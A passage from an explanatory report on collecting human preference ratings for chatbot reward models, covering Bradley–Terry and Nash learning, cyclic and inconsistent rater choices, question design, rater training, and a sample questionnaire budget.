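In the even cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time each, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A chatbot that always gave A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always gave C. In the uneven cycle, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the solution puts the most weight on C:

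| Preferences | Bradley–Terry scores | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Even cycle | no reason to favour any answer | A, B and C a third of the time each |
| Uneven cycle | always A | A 29%, B 14%, C 57% |
| 60% rank A, B, C; 40% rank B, C, A | always B | always A |

These results leave out the penalty for drifting. With that penalty, both methods would also depend on the starting model.

The methods disagree in the last row even though it contains no cycle. A beats each other answer 60% of the time, so no chatbot can beat one that always gives A, and Nash learning picks A. Bradley–Terry training favours B because B wins every comparison with C. Nash learning therefore prevents a worse answer, here C, from changing which of two good answers comes first.

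The solution can be hard to find. If a chatbot starts to favour A, C becomes a better reply, so training may keep moving around the cycle. Raheja and Pochhi cite a method, EGPO, that does converge on the solution. Giving different answers at random may be acceptable for poems but inappropriate for medical advice.

Nash learning helps with high-stakes errors only if most raters notice them. If 62% of raters prefer a badly formatted correct dose to a neat wrong one, it chooses the correct dose from those two answers, even when Bradley–Terry scores put the wrong dose slightly ahead. If only 43% prefer the correct dose, it chooses the dangerous one. It would also leave out the grant information, because it uses how often answers win, not how much they matter.

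Zhang and colleagues' general preference model did far better than Bradley–Terry on cyclic preferences, but it has not shown clear gains on ordinary benchmarks. Liu and colleagues list it among the reward-model changes that brought no consistent improvement. In their comparison of variants of one 27-billion-parameter model, the original Bradley–Terry version averaged 71.2% and the best modified version 71.0%, though their table does not give a separate score for the general preference model. Such benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can pick the better of two answers, so being able to represent a cycle does little to raise its score.

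### Modelling people's shortcuts

Some apparent noise comes from rules that people use to simplify a choice. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues tried to learn those rules from the kidney data. Their model first converts each characteristic of a patient into a number, then adds the numbers and compares the totals:

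$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i [h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)]}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the patients' values for characteristic $i$, and $h_i$ is a curve learned from one person's answers. The curve can include a threshold and can depend on another characteristic. For one participant, the difference between no dependants and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two. The years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants.

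In the second kidney study, this model predicted 90% of choices correctly, compared with 78% for the researchers' Bradley–Terry baseline. But ordinary logistic regression reached 89%, and all three methods reached 90% in the first study, so the model's main advantage is that it shows the rules a person uses. Better rules cannot remove the higher prediction error for people whose answers are unstable.

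Some choices look erratic only because, in a simpler model, every extra year or dependant counts equally. The model can account for those choices, but not for a cycle (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A), because each patient still gets one total. Cousins and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing A over C can be derived from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.

One of their own simulated decision-makers breaks that assumption. It compares two patients at a time, giving a point to whichever would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to anyone who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points. Suppose A would gain the most years but has no dependants and has not waited more than six years, B would gain fewer years and has dependants, and C would gain the fewest but has dependants and has waited more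 than six years. A and B tie, as do B and C, so it picks each patient in those pairs half the time. But C leads A by a point and is chosen over A 84% of the time. Any model that gives each patient a single total and fits the two ties must predict 50% for that pair.

The method could help with stakes if the number of people at risk were one of the characteristics. The curve for that number could show whether a rater ignores increases beyond some point, and a developer could then ask the rater whether to keep that rule. But these studies describe each kidney patient by only four or five characteristics. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, so the developer would first have to identify what could go wrong and how many people it could affect.

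## How should raters be asked?

Some contradictions in rating data come from the questions, which a developer can change. Researchers have tested only a few of the possible changes on people judging chatbot answers. The evidence for the others comes from experiments on gambling, moral choices and simple computer games, and from simulations.

### How many questions to repeat

Suppose a rater answers correctly 85% of the time, and a developer asks her each question three times. If her errors are independent, the majority of her answers is right 94% of the time:

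$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

Asking a rater the same question again does not correct an error she makes every time. Suppose she always misjudges 10% of the questions because she lacks some piece of knowledge, and slips at random on one in 18 of the rest. A single answer from her is right 85% of the time, and the majority of three is right only 89% of the time. Asking three different raters would help more, unless they all lack the same knowledge.

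Asking everything three times also triples the cost. Reward models tolerate moderate amounts of random error, as the experiments with swapped labels showed, so a developer will probably gain more by repeating a small sample to measure consistency. What matters is the number of repeats, whatever share of the questions they make up. If 75% of repeated answers match, which is typical of somebody who gives her usual answer 85% of the time, the 95% margins of error are:

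| Repeated questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Repeating 10% of a rater's 1,000 pairs is enough to tell a careful rater from one who guesses, but not to rank the careful ones. Four repeats from each of 100 raters are enough to estimate their average consistency, with a margin of error somewhat wider than ±4 percentage points because answers from the same person resemble each other. Comparing consistency across stakes takes more repeats. If answers match 80% of the time on grave questions and 70% on trivial ones, a developer needs about 290 repeats of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

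### Which form of answer to ask for

The best evidence from people judging chatbot answers supports asking raters which answer they prefer and how strongly. In the HelpSteer2 data, these comparisons produced a more accurate reward model than recording only the preferred answer. Rating each answer worked about as well in that data and, unlike a comparison, lets a rater report that both answers are dangerous. Since the two formats sometimes disagree, a developer could ask for a comparison with strength and add a separate box for "this answer could cause serious harm".

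In a best-and-worst question, the rater sees several answers and picks the best and the worst. With four answers, the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. If reading an answer takes a minute, the rater makes five comparisons in four minutes, while five separate pairs would take ten. This calculation doesn't show whether raters judge four long answers as carefully as two. A mistake about the best or worst answer can also make several comparisons wrong at once. The five comparisons can never form a cycle, so this format is a poor way to check whether a rater's preferences are transitive.

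### When a rater can't decide

A forced choice between A and B doesn't show whether a rater is indifferent or torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, such as honesty and kindness, each with its own weight. Their model adds up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are large and nearly equal.

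Suppose a rater's evidence is 0.30 for a frank answer to a frightened patient and 0.28 for a gentler one. Suppose also that it is 0.03 for one limerick and 0.01 for another. A Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference, which is 0.02 in both cases, so it gives both pairs the same preference probabilities.

People do seem to feel torn. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from the kidney research, each with one person talking through three choices. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, but they counted hedging and self-correction, which are common in any careful speech.

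To see what forced choices might cost, they simulated people with five priorities and fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to their choices. When undecided, the simulated people used one of three shortcuts:

| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

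The average loss is the share of the available utility that the learned rule loses over many decisions. The last column compares the rule's largest loss on a single decision with the most that any single decision could be worth. A developer who looked only at averages would conclude that forcing a choice is harmless.

Allowing an "undecided" answer also sped up learning in the simulations. With moderate indecision, the error in the estimated weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions, the error was still 0.16 with forced choices and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers. Separating indifference from conflict barely changed the speed of learning.

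However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and an algorithm picked the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. Asking for a one-line reason would use up most of the time saved. Keeping "equally good" and "can't decide" as separate buttons would also be useful, even if the distinction does not speed up learning, because only being torn between the options is a sign that something important is at stake on both sides.

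### Order, wording and time

If raters tend to favour one side, randomising which answer appears on the left removes most of the effect. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1.10, and a rater's habit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is on the left. The fitted gap is 1.60 if A is always on the left, but 1.04 if A is there half the time. Swapping the sides when a pair is repeated also shows how strong the habit is.

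Wording is harder to deal with, because rephrasing a question may change its meaning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. People compared pairs of short routes. Some routes had collected more points so far, while others showed better decisions because they headed for the goal.

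With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly towards the path with more points. Asking which path showed better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, answers shifted significantly towards the path with better decisions when the question was designed to make people consider where each path would leave them. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have its intended effect. It is safer to randomly assign raters different phrasings that should be equivalent, such as "90 of 100 patients recover" and "10 of 100 patients do not", and check whether their answers differ.

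Response times are easy to record and may indicate how strong a preference is. In the kidney experiments, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. But a quick answer can also come from a rater who has not read the text, or who has sensibly given up on a pair that is too hard to compare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human judgement, that the best use of time is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, and asks whether people do this when judging AI outputs. Until this is known, response time is best used as supporting evidence for the preference strength that raters state, after adjusting for the length of the answers and each rater's usual speed.

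### Showing people their contradictions

When a rater's answers conflict, the developer can ask her which should stand. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between lotteries for real money. Participants first saw rules such as transitivity, drawn with coloured circles, and said whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. They then made 33 lottery choices that the researchers had picked to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

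About 85% of participants selected each sensible rule. To check that people were not just agreeing with the experimenter, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, for example that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 11% selected these opposites. Participants who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

| Rule broken | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
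|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Same choice when asked again | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other combination of changes, often leaving a conflict. Most people treated intransitive choices and inconsistent repeated choices as mistakes, which is encouraging because these are the contradictions a developer can most easily find in rating data. Independence, the condition on mixing gambles, had much less support.

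Paid raters may be more willing to accept whatever rule they see. In an online version with 500 people from Prolific, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the opposite of independence were almost the same, at 31% and 22%. The comparison is not quite fair, because only people who had selected the opposite rule faced those conflicts, and they tended to score lower on questions testing their understanding. But the similarity suggests that some revisions reflect compliance or confusion.

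Online participants who changed their choices to fit the independence rule first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. The faster group may have felt strongly about the rule, or may not have thought about it for long.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says the main approaches in this line of research involve some "education" or "preaching". *On choice inconsistency* goes further and argues that people may regard neither of two conflicting choices as an error, because the context changed what they valued. The participants who switched sides in the electric-shock experiment to share the pain fairly are an example. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) takes the opposite view of conflicting choices about risk, and treats the choices people make after reconsidering as the better measure of their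 preferences.

A developer can allow for both possibilities by showing the rater the two answers without calling either a mistake, letting them keep both, and asking what differed between them. Storing the original answers is also worthwhile, because the developer can then compare a model trained on them with one trained on the revisions. The list of contradictions should be short, because people may resolve fewer conflicts as they go. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In a variant where people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

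### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can train people to choose as a model assumes, instead of finding a model that describes how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with their vehicle game, using two rules for judging a route. Partial return counts the points collected along the route, and regret measures how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones.

Suppose one route takes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another takes three steps straight towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A rater who judges by partial return would prefer the first route. But that route ends six steps further from the goal, which makes it four points worse overall, so a rater who judges by regret would prefer the second.

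Ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received no training. Each then judged 50 pairs of routes. Both kinds of training moved answers significantly towards the intended rule. Partial-return training in one game carried over to another, but regret training did not, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. The statistical tests appear to treat each answer as a separate sample, although each group had only ten people, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

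Better conformity did not always produce a better reward function. Training people in regret helped the learner find near-optimal routes more often, but training them in partial return made it do worse than with untrained people, at least in the game they had trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to a technical weakness of partial return. That result doesn't match their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned reward functions.

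One objection to training raters is that it changes what the developer measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express their values. That is plausible in the game, because they taught everyone the points for each outcome and could check the answers against them, but nobody can give a rater the correct points for honesty and kindness. If a developer trains raters to ignore tone, their answers may fit a Bradley–Terry model better while leaving out something the raters care about.

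Ordinary rating guidelines already influence answers in this way, so untrained raters are influenced too. Raters also adjust their answers without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

Rater training can reasonably cover facts and arithmetic, such as how to compare 2 in 1,000 with 1 in 100, but should leave value judgements to the raters. Teaching them that ten injuries are always ten times as bad as one would make their answers about stakes consistent, but the consistency would come from the instructions rather than from their own preferences.

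### Values that no single comparison shows

Some values concern how a system behaves across many cases. Suppose a woman has to say how a clinic should divide two appointments, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, between her sister Ana and a stranger, Ben. She mainly wants each of them to get one, but slightly favours Ana.

Suppose a rater wants two appointments shared fairly between her sister Ana and Ben, but slightly prefers Ana. If a developer asks her only who should get Monday's appointment, the fair answer depends on who gets Tuesday's. If she considers Ana and Ben equally likely to get Tuesday's, her slight preference for Ana decides her answer. The same happens when she is asked only about Tuesday. A model fitted to her answers would therefore give both appointments to Ana.

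In Flanigan and Si's version of this example, a rule's value is a weighted average of its fairness and its favour to family. With weights of 90% and 10%, splitting the appointments is worth 0.95, giving both to Ana is worth 0.10, and giving both to Ben is worth 0. The model predicts every answer correctly, yet it picks giving both to Ana, which is nearly the worst rule. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal how much weight the person gives to fairness.

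The proof assumes that she treats every arrangement of the other cases alike. A real person might assume that Ben will get Tuesday's appointment, or ask, and then her answer would partly reflect her view of fairness. Nobody has tested the theory by comparing people's answers about single cases with their views on whole rules, so we don't know how much this matters in practice.

For chatbots, equal treatment is a likely example. A rater may want the chatbot to take chest pain as seriously in a woman as in a man, but comparing two answers to a woman cannot show this preference. A developer could present two requests that differ only in the patient's sex and ask the rater to choose both answers together. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. They acknowledge that turning the descriptions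 into utility functions may introduce errors.

### Asking about small and large stakes

The evidence on how to ask about stakes comes from outside chatbot rating. In the disaster-relief experiments, people paid more attention to numbers when they saw them side by side. This suggests that raters need to see what each fault would do, and to how many people, and should judge the same trade-off at several sizes.

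To avoid the limits that household budgets put on stated payments, a developer can ask raters to exchange one harm for another:

> A wrong dose in a leaflet puts one patient in hospital for a night. A confusing layout wastes five minutes of each reader's time. How many readers would have to lose five minutes for the two faults to be equally bad?

The developer then asks the same question with 10 patients and with 100. A further advantage of this method is that a rater can care less about each additional person and still give proportional answers. Suppose her concern grows with the square root of the number affected, for both harms. If she considers one patient spending a night in hospital as bad as 400 readers losing five minutes each, she will consider 100 patients doing so as bad as 40,000 readers. If she answered 500 readers for 100 patients, there would need to be another explanation,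 such as that she overlooked the number of patients or that her concern levels off faster for hospital stays than for lost time.

Raters should be able to answer that no number would be enough. Those who give this answer can then choose between the night in hospital and a somewhat milder harm, such as a day of nausea, to show whether they reject every trade or only this one. Noise can distort exchange rates, as it can the paired valuations of lotteries, so medians are safer than means.

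Common reference outcomes help put different requests on one scale. A developer might use five lost minutes, a lost day, a night in hospital and a death, and ask raters to place each fault among them. Without them, "much better" may describe a slightly livelier poem in one question and a corrected overdose in the next. The estimated ratios of severity between neighbouring outcomes will still contain errors. If each ratio is typically off by a factor of 2.5, about as much as the researchers' comparisons of written works, the errors over the three steps from five lost minutes to a death combine to a factor of about 5. The developer can check this by asking some raters to compare the two ends directly.

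### What the AI Security Institute wants to know

One question in AISI's agenda is whether developers should give more weight to answers that raters are confident about. In the earlier dosage example, the fitted penalty was only 1.39 because 40% of raters missed the error and guessed. If those raters said they were unsure and the developer counted their votes at a fifth of the normal weight, the penalty would double to 2.77. But raters who miss the wrong dose and confidently choose the neater answer would keep their full weight.

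AISI also asks whether pooling raters, letting them discuss their preferences or giving them more time improves training, and how raters can best use AI assistants without ignoring them or following them blindly. There is some evidence that assistance helps, since raters with search engines and other tools improved the Skywork reward model more than raters without them. Raters who discuss a pair should record their own answers first, because answers given afterwards are not independent. AISI's agenda calls for experiments on how small changes in the inputs affect procedures that rely on human judges, a question on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

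These questions assume that each output has a quality that could in theory be known. That assumption suits an error such as a wrong dose better than a choice between frankness and kindness. The agenda also does not ask whether people apply the same values to small and large matters. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is broader. Its five obstacles to human supervision include context-sensitive judgement and "plural and contested values".

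### A questionnaire for $5,000

Suppose a developer has $5,000 to find out how consistently raters judge medical answers. At $20 an hour, this pays for 50 raters to work five hours each, split between two sessions a week apart. Fees and the cost of preparing the answers are extra.

| Part | Minutes per rater | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **First session** | | |
| Practice, then priorities in the rater's own words | 20 | Proposal, untested |
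| 60 comparisons with strength, "equally good" and "can't decide" | 120 | Chatbot raters for strength; simulations for "can't decide" |
| 10 pairs with an obvious answer | 10 | Arithmetic |
| 6 exchange questions, each at one size | 12 | Surveys on wildlife and safety |
| **Second session** | | |
| 20 repeated comparisons, with sides swapped | 40 | Small retest of chatbot users; kidney choices |
| 10 comparisons from the first session, reworded | 20 | Vehicle game |
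| The same 6 exchanges, each at three sizes side by side | 30 | Disaster-relief choices |
| 4 pairs of requests judged together | 12 | Theory |
| Up to 12 contradictions to reconsider | 36 | Lottery choices |

In the first session, 30 of the 60 comparisons come from ten sets of three answers, so that cycles can appear. The second session repeats six of those sets in full, which gives 300 repeated sets across all raters. If every rater had a fixed ranking of the answers and made errors in 14% of comparisons, about three sets would show the same cycle twice. Twenty such sets would be good evidence that some preferences are cyclic.

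The 1,000 repeated comparisons give a margin of error of about ±3 points for the group's average consistency, or slightly more because each rater supplies 20 of them. If half involve serious faults and half trivial ones, the developer can detect a difference in consistency of about 8 points between the two. Twenty repeats are too few to judge any one rater, so nobody should lose work because of them.

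For the exchange questions, each rater sees two of the six trade-offs with 1 patient, two with 10 and two with 100 in the first session. This gives 100 answers at each size that no earlier answer to the same question has influenced. If individual answers typically vary by a factor of 4.5, the developer can estimate how much the typical answer rises from 1 patient to 100 to within a factor of about 1.5, which is easily precise enough to tell a hundredfold rise from a twofold one.

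If answers rise little in the first session but nearly a hundredfold when raters see the sizes side by side, the raters probably care about the numbers but overlook them when they see only one size at a time. The developer should then show several sizes together when collecting training data. If answers rise little in both sessions, the contradictions shown at the end matter more. A rater who equated 1 patient with 1,000 readers and 100 patients with 2,000 readers would see both answers, along with the 100,000 readers that her first answer implies for 100 patients. She could change either answer, or keep both and explain why.

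The questionnaire yields 3,000 ordinary comparisons, while spending the whole budget on them would yield 7,500. The loss of 4,500 is small for a developer who plans to collect hundreds of thousands, and who could run the questionnaire before choosing the format for the rest.
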